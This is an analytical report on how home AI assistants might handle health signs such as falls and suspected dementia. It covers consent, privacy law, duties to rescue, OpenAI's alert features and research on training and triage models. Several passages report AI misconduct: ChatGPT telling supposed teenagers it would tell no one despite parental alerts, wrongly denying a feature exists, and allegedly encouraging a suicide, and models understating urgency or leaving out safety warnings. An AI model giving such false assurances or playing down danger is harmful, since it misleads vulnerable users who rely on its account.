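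Saying nothing also carries risks. The USPSTF lists financial misjudgements and failure to follow treatment among the burdens of cognitive impairment. It also reports that primary care fails to recognise dementia in 29% to 76% of patients who have it, depending on the study, so the assistant can't assume that somebody else has noticed.

The assistant can avoid some of the harm by choosing carefully when and how to raise the subject. It should wait until he is alone and not already upset, and it shouldn't bring it up at bedtime. He may also forget the conversation, and if the assistant starts from the beginning each time, he could get the same bad news repeatedly. It could instead offer to put a note in his calendar, in his own words, and later ask whether he has had a chance to follow it up.

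### Does he have a right not to know?

Nearly four in five Americans say they would want to know if they had Alzheimer's before the symptoms became disruptive, according to the letter to Congress. The letter is part of a campaign for wider testing, so the figure may have been chosen because it is encouraging. Even if it is accurate, more than one in five people didn't say they would want to know.

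People's behaviour suggests more reluctance. In IU-CHOICE, 38% of the people assessed for eligibility declined to take part, and two thirds of those who then screened positive refused the next step. They may have had other reasons, such as inconvenience or a belief that the test was wrong. Still, agreeing to a memory test evidently doesn't mean that someone wants a diagnosis.

The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine protects such reluctance. It entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but requires others to respect a wish not to be told. The legal philosopher Roberto Andorno defended this right not to know in 2004 as a matter of autonomy, but held that the person must have expressed the wish because nobody can presume it. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued in 2001 that autonomy can't support a right to ignorance, because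 someone who lacks important facts about their own life is less able to run it.

Both arguments are reasonable in Case B. The man might want to enjoy three good years without worrying about dementia. But he might also make a decision in those years, such as lending his savings to a nephew, that he would have made differently had he known. For a slow condition with limited treatment, his preference seems the better guide, because he has to live with either outcome.

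When the assistant asks him on its first day what he would want to know, it should therefore ask more than one question. Someone who doesn't want to hear about possible dementia may well want to hear that he has suddenly become confused, which could be a sign of infection. He may also want practical warnings such as "The gas is on", and not wanting to hear a diagnosis doesn't mean he has declined those.

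If he chooses not to be told about slow changes, the assistant should also stop looking for them. Otherwise it would build up a file on his memory that he doesn't want and that somebody else might read. His refusal doesn't permit the assistant to tell his daughter instead, which would make him the only person in the family who didn't know. If he later asks, "Is my memory getting worse?", he has changed his mind, and the assistant should answer honestly.

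### What should it say?

The assistant could describe what happened, report a detector's output or name a disease. Each needs different evidence:

| Wording | What has to be true | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| "You may be developing dementia" | A lasting decline, with other causes unlikely | The assistant can't rule out the other causes |
| "Your speech suggests cognitive decline" | The detector is right, which might be the case for 27% of flags | He can't check it |
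| "You asked about bin day three times today, and I answered each time" | The assistant heard and counted correctly | He may think of dementia anyway |

The last wording is the easiest to defend, because it makes no claim about the cause and he can correct it. For example, he may have been asking for a neighbour on the phone, or may not have heard the answers over the kettle.

Telling a 76-year-old that he keeps repeating himself can still do harm, because he will probably think of dementia without any help. Leaving the word out could also seem evasive. The assistant can give the range of causes: "Poor sleep, low mood and some medicines can do this, and so can memory problems. A doctor could help find out which." If he asks directly whether it might be dementia, the assistant should answer, "It might be, but I can't tell."

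A single lapse, such as forgetting bin day, isn't worth mentioning, and three in a day may only mean a bad day. The assistant has more reason to speak when different kinds of evidence suggest decline over several weeks, as in Case B. If he isn't interested, the assistant could raise the subject once more after a month or two if things have got worse, but any more than that would be nagging.

### Who else should hear?

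The assistant should normally tell the man first. He can check the facts and knows things the assistant doesn't, such as that he started new tablets in August. Some people with dementia can't recognise their own decline, so he may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. That is a reason for him to choose, while he is well, someone the assistant may tell if he dismisses repeated warnings. If he hasn't chosen anyone, a suspicion about his memory isn't enough to justify telling someone else.

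A doctor can do more with the information than a relative can. But software as accurate as the clinic system would send doctors 418 messages for every 1,000 older people, 303 of them about people without MCI. That system was suggested only as a way to decide who should have a short test such as the MoCA. A message could also put a suspicion in his medical record before anyone had examined him. The assistant would do better to help him make an appointment and offer him a list of dates and examples to take along. He can leave out anything he considers private, or leave the list at home.

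Telling a relative about suspected cognitive decline is riskier than telling them about a fall, because the information is easier to misuse. A son who learns that his father is losing his memory might use that to get control of the house, or to challenge a will that favours his sister. Most relatives have no such plans, but the assistant can't identify the ones who do.

Financial signs of cognitive decline may be misleading. If a nephew has been secretly emptying the man's account, some of the man's bills will go unpaid. An assistant that reports the missed bills to the nephew, as the relative who "helps with the money", would be warning the thief and letting him blame the man's memory. The man should therefore be able to choose one contact for falls and another for concerns about his memory. The second should preferably be someone who doesn't handle his finances or stand to inherit.

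Access to recordings raises the same problem. Cohn and colleagues suggest that relatives could help a smart speaker recognize the speech of someone with dementia by listening to recordings and correcting the transcripts, as long as the user controls when and whether they can listen. This could help a man who keeps saying "lamp" and getting no light. But a relative who corrects a month of his commands will also hear every question he repeats, so if he agrees to the corrections, he also lets that relative judge his memory.

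## What do law and company practice require now?

Few laws deal specifically with machines that detect illness at home. Nobody can sue or fine a home assistant, so any duty to act falls on people and companies, such as the manufacturer, a monitoring centre that receives an alarm, or a relative who gets a message. Their duties depend mostly on the country and on what they promised.

### Duties to rescue

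In October 2016, a man in his eighties collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen, Germany. Several customers walked past or over him to reach the cash machines before one called for help, and he died about a week later. Three of those who had walked past said they thought he was a homeless man sleeping. A court fined them between €2,400 and €3,600, although medical evidence suggested earlier help wouldn't have saved him.

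German criminal law requires anyone who comes across an accident or emergency to give whatever necessary help can reasonably be expected of them. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. In France, the maximum is normally five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. Calling for help can be enough to fulfil the duty there.

Both offences depend on a person realising that someone is in danger. If only the software has detected the woman in Case A, the manufacturer's staff don't know she is on the floor, so these laws would rarely apply to them. The laws fit a call-centre worker who sees her alarm and ignores it, or a son who reads the message and does nothing. German courts can also hold someone responsible for the death or injury itself if they had taken on the job of protecting the victim.

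Most common-law jurisdictions, including England and nearly all American states, impose no general duty to rescue. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a claim against a man who had urged a visitor to jump into a water-filled trench and then let him drown. Vermont is one of the exceptions, but its maximum fine for failing to help is $100. Some relationships create a duty, such as a hotel's relationship with its guests, but selling someone a smart speaker usually doesn't.

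### When a promise creates a duty

A company can take on a duty by offering protection. Under a rule many American courts follow, someone who undertakes to protect another person must do so with reasonable care, even if unpaid. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger, or if the harm happens because the person relied on them.

English courts reason similarly. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance for a woman having an asthma attack, and the control room said it was on its way. The ambulance took about 40 minutes to arrive, and the woman stopped breathing before she reached hospital. The Court of Appeal held the ambulance service liable, partly because she could have travelled another way if the service had admitted the delay.

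Calling a device a "guardian" in an advertisement probably doesn't create a duty. A promise to detect hard falls and call emergency services is more specific, and someone might rely on it. A daughter who used to ring her mother every morning may stop once her mother wears the watch. If the watch then fails because the company tested it carelessly, the mother could be worse off than without it.

She would still find it hard to win. Even a well-made detector misses some falls, so a missed fall doesn't prove carelessness, and makers usually warn buyers that this can happen. She would also have to show that faster help would have prevented the harm. She might be able to show this for pressure sores after a night on the floor, but not for the broken hip that put her there.

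A general assistant that comes with no safety promise can still make one in conversation. Suppose it tells the woman in Case A, "I've called your son," but the message never goes out. She may stop shouting for the neighbours, much as the doctor in *Kent* stopped looking for other transport.

These rules can make silence the safest choice for a company. In much of the United States, a company may owe nothing if its speaker recognises a fall and does nothing, but it may owe damages if the speaker tries to help and does it badly. Product liability law partly corrects this. A revised EU directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and doesn't require people injured by a defective product to prove carelessness. But a court will still ask how much safety people were entitled to expect, and a speaker sold for playing music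 may not have to detect falls.

### When alarm companies fail

Security and pendant-alarm companies have faced claims like these for decades, and their contracts often protect them. In *Spengler v. ADT Security Services* (2007), a woman who couldn't speak because of cancer set off her alarm. ADT sent the emergency crew to the wrong address, and she died. A federal appeals court applying Michigan law held that ADT's duty came only from its contract, which capped damages at $500.

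In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher disregarded a fire signal from a Manhattan skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company's contract could exclude liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, which means something close to reckless indifference.

In the UK, a business can't use its terms to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury that its negligence causes. The EU directive also bars companies from using a contract to avoid its rules. A company could therefore owe $500 for a failure in Michigan and the full value of the claim for the same failure in the UK.

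### Can a company be a Good Samaritan?

Every American state has a Good Samaritan law. These laws typically protect someone who gives emergency help in good faith and without pay, unless they behave recklessly. A neighbour who hurts the woman while lifting her off the floor would have a good chance of protection.

The company that makes her assistant would have a weaker case because it charges for the device or a subscription, and many of these laws cover only help at the scene of the emergency. It could argue that the rescue feature is free, but a court might answer that the feature helps sell the watch.

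In 2000 the US Congress shielded people who use a defibrillator in an emergency, and those who provide one, from most negligence claims, though providers must meet conditions such as proper maintenance. Lawmakers could similarly protect a company from claims over false calls made in good faith, as long as it tests its detector and reports the results. Unconditional protection would be a mistake because it would remove a reason to reduce the false calls that burden ambulance services.

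### Whom may it tell?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose main rules the UK has kept, requires a specific legal ground for using health data. The EU's top court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals sensitive facts gets the same protection. An assistant's note that the man in Case B may be losing his memory is therefore probably health data, even if it comes from questions about bin day.

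One legal ground for using health data under the GDPR is explicit consent. Another allows a company to use the data to protect someone's vital interests if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious woman on a kitchen floor clearly meets that test, so the GDPR doesn't prevent the company from calling an ambulance. The vital-interests ground doesn't cover a woman who understands the danger and refuses, or the man in Case B, who can be asked. A company would normally need his explicit consent to message his daughter.

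The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It lets them share relevant information with relatives who are involved in an incapacitated patient's care, or disclose it to prevent a serious and imminent threat. HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a company that sells a speaker directly to a customer. Consumer-protection law can punish that company for breaking its own privacy promises, and some states have additional rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires consent to share health data unless sharing it is necessary for a service the person asked for. A company could satisfy most of these rules by asking during set-up whom the assistant may tell, and about what.

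### A chatbot that contacts a friend

Chatbots that notice signs of suicidal thinking are the nearest working example of a general assistant that contacts other people unprompted. OpenAI began offering adults such a feature in ChatGPT in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Automated systems then look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.

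A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If the reviewers also think it looks serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short email, text or in-app message. The message says only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert advice. It includes nothing from the chat.

The feature matches the escalation ladder in telling the user first and a named contact second, but it doesn't then call an ambulance. In 2025 OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Information Age reported that the company did sometimes contact the authorities about threats to other people.

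OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, but it doesn't explain whether removing the contact after ChatGPT's warning stops an alert that reviewers are already considering.

The feature also helps only people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account in September, and the app never mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. ChatGPT hadn't told the reporter, her editor or several other users about the feature either. An OpenAI spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no figures, and said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode. If a home speaker had the same limitation, nobody could use the feature through it.

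The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone already in distress, when choosing is much harder.

### Did alerts to parents work?

OpenAI has offered a similar service to parents since 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide and self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested the alerts and published the results in October as *ChatGPT for Teens*.

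In one test, the researchers opened more than a dozen accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, including Amara, 14, who asks for a plan to end her life. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, and the conversations ranged from under five minutes to an hour. They also ran a longer set of prompts on two other accounts, after psychiatrists had decided which prompts called for crisis help.

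| Test | Prompts that called for crisis help | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts, one conversation each | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | None |
| One account before the August launch, 990 prompts | 541 | 2, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One account after the launch, 450 prompts | 251 | 2, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

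A parent needs to hear about a crisis only once, so two alerts for 251 prompts is less bad than it sounds. The new accounts are more worrying, because a teenager's first disclosure may be the only one. Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is.

OpenAI disputes this. It told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the delay lets OpenAI check the adult's identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong parent or to someone dangerous.

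The objection is partly right. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts require, though Common Sense Media doesn't say how many. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer, so linking time could explain part of the difference that the researchers attributed to history. But other new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. The test therefore shows that alerts can fail after an explicit disclosure, but not how often. It also didn't measure how many alerts parents get about teenagers who are fine.

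The two alerts after the launch didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was a minute or a day old. Faster alerts are possible. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

### The people who read the messages

Human review should catch some false alerts, but it needs enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

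According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's data suggest that 0.15% of users, or about 1.35 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If one in a hundred of them had a trusted contact and needed one review that week, the team would have about 80 cases an hour. If all of them did, it would have about 8,000 an hour.

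Review also means that a stranger may read someone's most private conversations, and not only in emergencies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. A user who accepts review in emergencies hasn't necessarily accepted it for improving models, so a company should ask about each separately.

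### Lawsuits and proposed duties

Most of the lawsuits against chatbot companies concern what the chatbot told a person who later died. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT began as help with schoolwork and became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. They asked the court to order alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

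In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a similar suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, go ahead. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was liable. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October. Families who win a case against a bankrupt company may recover little, which is a reason to require precautions before anyone is hurt.

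California requires some chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis help, but it doesn't require the company to tell a parent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms, test their products for child safety, and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards that get in the way of growth.

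A duty of care wouldn't necessarily require alerts. A company might satisfy it with better crisis referrals, or by designing a chatbot that doesn't encourage people to depend on it. But once a company offers alerts, the older rule about undertakings may apply. A parent who stops checking a child's phone because ChatGPT is supposed to alert them has relied on it, much like the daughter who stops ringing her mother.

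### Should alerts be compulsory?

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows why some people might want compulsory alerts. She was 29 and told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts for months, while her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how ill she was. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line. After her death in 2025, her parents decided not to sue, and her mother now campaigns for the industry to change.

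An optional feature could easily miss someone like her, while compulsory alerts would at least reach somebody. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

However, alerts might reach the wrong person. Amara, the invented 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father, and her account would probably alert him. Compulsory alerts for adults would also need a contact the user never chose.

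False alerts would also be common. Even if a system caught all 1.35 million ChatGPT users at risk in a week and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others, about 900,000 of its alerts, or two in every five, would be false.

The most serious objection is that people who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it, or move to one with fewer safeguards. Nobody has measured how many would do so. It also isn't clear how much they would lose, since confiding in a chatbot protects someone only if it leads to help, and Rottenberg's mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

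For adults, requiring companies to offer the choice seems better than requiring the alert. Every user could name a contact or decline to when they open an account, before they have anything to hide. The chatbot would also have to be honest about the arrangement. Tech Times UK quotes a Common Sense Media director as saying that, during the group's tests, ChatGPT told supposed teenagers it wouldn't tell anyone about their conversations. That promise would be false on an account with parental alerts, and a teenager who discovers this may never trust the chatbot again.

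### From suicidal messages to a fall at home

Several parts of Trusted Contact would suit the woman in Case A. She would choose her son in advance, he would agree to the role, and the assistant would speak to her before messaging him. The risk that she stops confiding is also smaller, because the assistant hears a thud whether or not she wants to talk about it.

If a reviewer took an hour to look at her case, almost any fall she couldn't get up from would become a long lie. Pendant alarm operators avoid this by answering calls as they come in, and an assistant's maker would have to do the same or let the software act without a reviewer.

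The alert would need to contain more detail. A vague message protects someone who has talked about suicide, but a son who reads only that "a safety concern came up" might finish his meeting before checking on his mother. He needs to know that she fell in the kitchen at 2:14 and hasn't answered.

Case B is closer to the chatbot because there is time for a person to review the evidence, and the man has said things he may not want repeated. But a reviewer checking the assistant's suspicion would have to read or listen to months of conversation in his kitchen, including what his visitors said. The man could check the same evidence himself in a few minutes, without a stranger hearing any of it.

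## How could this judgement be trained?

Developers have three main ways to teach an assistant when to act. Software could learn a rule from cases that experts have judged, a model could learn timing from video, or a general AI model could follow written guidance. Whichever they choose, someone has to decide what the assistant should have done in each example, and with health signs the right action is often unclear.

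### Learning a rule from judged cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot can remind them again, accept the refusal, or email an overseer, who is usually a doctor. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons say that, as far as they know, Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

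The Andersons scored each action from −2, for a serious violation, to +2 on three duties: doing good, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Their software learned to balance the duties from a similar dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker can accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. The scoring allowed only 18 different cases, and the Andersons gave the software the ethicists' answers to four. The software began with a rule so broad that it ranked any action above any other, then added conditions until the rule fitted the four examples. The finished rule matched the ethicists' answers in the other 14 cases.

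Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or give up a large benefit.

Suppose a man refuses a heart tablet at 10:00. His doctor has told the robot that missing it could do considerable harm, or 2 points, after eight hours. If the harm builds up steadily, it reaches 1 point at 14:00, and the scores might then be:

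| Action at 14:00 | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the doctor | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If 1 point is enough to count as harm, the robot now emails the doctor. If the man had refused a vitamin whose benefit could never exceed 1 point, the robot would have left him alone.

The robot's version of the rule assumes that the patient is a competent adult and drops the original's condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. This changes the rule from soft paternalism to hard paternalism. If the woman in Case A understands the danger and still refuses an ambulance, her decision may be overridden under the robot's version but not under the original.

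Neither version can represent doubt about what has happened. The doctor tells the robot how harmful a missed tablet would be, but nobody can tell an assistant in advance what a thud in the kitchen means. The scores also leave out the ambulance crew's time and the difference between telling a doctor and telling a daughter. By 2017 the Andersons had a version with seven duties that could respond when someone stayed still for a long time or ignored a warning. It scored a warning at −1 for autonomy and notifying someone at −2, much like two rungs of the escalation ladder. But it still worked from a list of facts without probabilities.

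The Andersons think machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. That is a sensible limit on calling ambulances, but it doesn't settle Case B, because ethicists disagree about whether to tell the man, and staying silent is also a decision. Asking him on the first day what he would want to know avoids the problem better than any learned rule could.

### Learning when to speak from video

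Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Guanxing Technology trained an assistant on examples of good timing. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* calls their system ProAgent, but it is unrelated to the 2025 wearable system of the same name.

ProAgent uses two models. A small timing model processes the scene almost five times a second and chooses whether to respond. If it chooses to respond, a larger model selects whom to address and what to say, or which device to operate. The timing model continues to monitor the scene while the larger one runs.

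The researchers turned 20,258 videos into 224,268 training sequences, most of them up to about 16 seconds long. These contain about two million labelled decisions, and silence is the correct choice in 53% of them. Annotators could watch a whole video to find when help became useful, but the model saw only what had happened up to each decision. The researchers left out any stretch where the right choice was unknown.

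That makes the labels cleaner, but unclear moments, such as a thud followed by quiet, are the ones a home assistant most needs to learn from. The mix of data also differs greatly from that in a home, where the assistant should almost always stay silent. Only 2,280 of the sequences, about 1%, show the start of something abnormal. Most of the rest show everyday activities such as cooking and exercise.

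The researchers then tested ProAgent on 200 videos. When they told it what to help with, its F1 score was 42.43%, against 36.16% for the best rival. When they gave it only a standing role, such as "cooking assistant", its score fell to 33.45% and its false triggers rose from 0.04 to 0.18 a minute. At the higher rate, someone awake for 16 hours would hear about 170 unwanted remarks a day.

That is already only one false trigger in about 1,600 decisions. To limit false triggers to one a week while making decisions at the same pace, the timing model could trigger wrongly only once in nearly 2.9 million decisions, though many of those would be about almost identical scenes.

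The rate of false triggers on an ordinary day could be higher or lower. The researchers chose videos in which something worth commenting on happens, so a quiet afternoon might set off far fewer responses. But ordinary days also include things the clips may lack, such as a nap, a visitor, or an actor collapsing on television. Some of the "false" triggers may have been useful, since the researchers counted any response outside the marked times as false. Measuring the rate requires long recordings of uneventful days, like the 76 hours that Junca and Junca collected in one room.

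In a separate test of 250 questions, the timing model's most common mistake was speaking too early. It responded too early 71 times and too late 10 times, missed 26 questions, and responded within two seconds of the right moment on the other 143.

### The robot test

The researchers also ran 60 cases on Reachy Mini, a small robot, and compared ProAgent with several general models. Twenty cases called for guidance during a task, 20 for a warning about an error or danger, and 20 for noticing what a person needed. The score is the share of required steps that the system completed correctly, and it drops to zero if the steps are out of order.

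| System | Warnings: average timing error | Warnings: score | Noticing needs: average timing error | Noticing needs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.3 seconds | 0.89 | 2.0 seconds | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.1 seconds | 0.71 | 11.1 seconds | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.6 seconds | 0.83 | 9.2 seconds | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4 seconds | 0.33 | 10.1 seconds | 0.19 |

In the video tests, the closed models took 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about one second. Part of the gap may come from slow connections, since the closed models' times include sending data to and from a remote server. An assistant could therefore use a small local model to spot urgent signs quickly, even if a larger model judges them better.

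In one recording, a person slumps back onto a sofa, and the robot comes over and stays nearby. The researchers point out that the cause is uncertain and that doing more would need more evidence and authority. They didn't test whether the robot would call someone when it should.

In this design, the larger model can respond only when the smaller timing model triggers it, so its medical knowledge doesn't help if the timing model fails to recognise slurred speech as important. Case B is even harder to handle, because the man's decline takes four months and the training sequences last seconds.

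### When people adapt to the robot

The people in recorded videos also can't react to the assistant. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) sets out a framework for dealing with this limitation. It distinguishes three levels of robot help. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how they will pursue it, a collaborative robot knows only the goal, and a robot at the highest level, unprompted help, has to infer both from what it has seen.

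Patel and Chernova measure a robot's benefit by comparing life with it to life without it:

benefit = (V with robot − V without) − (C with robot − C without)

V is the value of everything the person gets done, and C is what they give up to do it, mainly effort. A robot that puts away a pan the person still needs raises C, because they have to get it out again.

They then tested earlier methods with a language model simulating a person who adapted to what the robot did. Methods that had looked good on fixed data did much worse, and some created more work than they saved. The tests involved household help, not emergencies, but people would surely adapt to a health assistant too. For example, someone might get into the habit of answering "okay" to every check-in, and recorded video would not show that happening.

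The framework fits health signs less well in other ways. It assumes that people are pursuing goals, and an unconscious woman isn't. It also treats adapting to a person's changing needs as an aim for future robots. But a robot that adapted to the repeated questions of the man in Case B might never notice that he was getting worse.

### Giving a general model written guidance

A developer can also write a document describing how a general model should behave and train the model to follow it. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Under the versions in force around the start of 2026, Claude should point the person to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if a business has restricted it to other subjects. OpenAI's model should offer safety advice and suggest emergency help when harm seems imminent.

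Both documents set tighter limits on contacting anyone else. OpenAI wants its model to stick to conversation unless the user tells it to intervene in the real world. Anthropic wants limits on how far Claude goes to prevent harms that nobody asked it to address. For now, Anthropic also rules out Claude reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, but a collapse isn't wrongdoing, so that rule doesn't settle whether Claude may call an ambulance.

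These rules suit conversations better than emergencies like Case A, where the woman is on the kitchen floor. Pointing her to emergency services is useless if she can't answer. Most of the problem would be solved if she had authorised the assistant in advance to call for help. In Case B, both the documents and the ethical arguments support telling the man rather than his daughter.

### Do language models recognise emergencies?

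A model can follow such guidance only if it recognises the danger. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, and found that it sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department, along with about 10% of the other cases.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Their team included Eric Horvitz, who built LookOut in the 1990s. They asked several models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers shows how sure a model has to be before it recommends emergency care. Working the threshold formula backwards from that level of certainty then shows how the model weighs a missed emergency against a needless trip.

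The models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, were good at ranking the cases by urgency. Much of GPT-5-mini's trouble was therefore probably its threshold for referral. When Yamin and colleagues told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. The other models they highlighted caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

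*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that no stage of these models' training required them to represent how much worse one kind of mistake can be than another. The results from Yamin and colleagues partly support this, because the models' default thresholds varied widely and nobody had deliberately chosen them. But the results also show that a plain sentence about how bad each kind of mistake is can correct much of the problem. Claude models' thresholds moved in the right direction but not far enough, and some small models' thresholds hardly moved when the models had no time to reason.

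Even the best of these results would mean too many false alarms in a home. If one health sign in 1,000 were a real emergency, a model that caught every emergency but also raised an alarm for 12% of the other signs would be correct in only one of every 121 alarms.

Models also become less cautious in conversation. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 cases with a clear level of urgency. The models either picked one of four levels or replied to the patient freely. All 12 understated the urgency more often in their free replies. The table shows how often each of three models did so.

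| Model | Picking a level | Replying freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% |

Newer models may do better, but the gap matters for a home assistant because it mostly talks. The assistant could silently pick a level first, then work out what to say.

The wording of a complaint can also mislead models. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when the wording varies in medically unimportant ways. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) opened conversations with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" from a patient who might have a blood clot. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before learning anything more. A short written instruction to ask questions first reduced this to zero.

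The instruction didn't reliably make the models ask the right question. In one case, a patient who thought they had food poisoning had skipped their insulin. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. All three gave warnings in response to "chest hurt" without any instruction. The study used just four invented patients, but it suggests that models respond well to alarming words and poorly to someone who plays down a problem, as many older people do after a fall.

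### Do they mention dangers nobody asked about?

A home assistant also has to raise problems that the person hasn't mentioned. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in five contained a high-risk answer, and recurring faults included missing safety warnings and failing to send people to a professional. Another AI model scored the answers, so the figure measures risk, not the number of people harmed.

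Even when a model notices and mentions a problem, the person may miss it. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed 10 answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the answer, and the rest mostly helped with the original question. If the man in Case B asks for a recipe, an assistant should tell him the gas is on before it lists the ingredients.

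Training may be part of the reason models stay silent. *IatroBench* (2026) argues that a model learns to hold back when developers punish it heavily for dangerous statements but hardly at all for omissions. It cites a study of 31 models in which omissions made up 76.6% of clinical errors. Developers can correct this by including training examples in which the model should have spoken up, but only if they can identify those cases.

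### Why good examples are hard to get

Real emergencies are rare, and staged ones are a poor substitute for training, as they are with fall detectors. Staged language is also unrealistic, because an actor following a script says "I've fallen and I can't get up", while a real person may say "I'm fine, just resting."

Experts also disagree about the right answer. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency doctors judge each of 667 cases, and the doctors were seriously split on 217 of them, or about a third. Training a model on the majority view teaches it to give confident answers even in these cases. A developer could instead train it to predict the split, for example that three doctors out of five would send the patient to hospital.

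But a 3–2 split doesn't mean a 60% chance of an emergency. As Yamin and colleagues point out, two doctors can agree on the probability and still recommend different things, because they weigh a false alarm against a missed emergency differently. Developers should therefore ask each doctor how likely an emergency is, and how likely it would have to be before they called an ambulance. They should train the model on the first answer, since the second is a value judgement that the person at home may have a better claim to make.

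The hardest examples to label are the ones in which the assistant stayed silent. An ambulance crew finds out whether a call was justified, but when the assistant ignores a thud, usually nobody checks. If a developer counts silence as correct whenever no harm is reported, it will train the assistant to keep ignoring signs it should have acted on.

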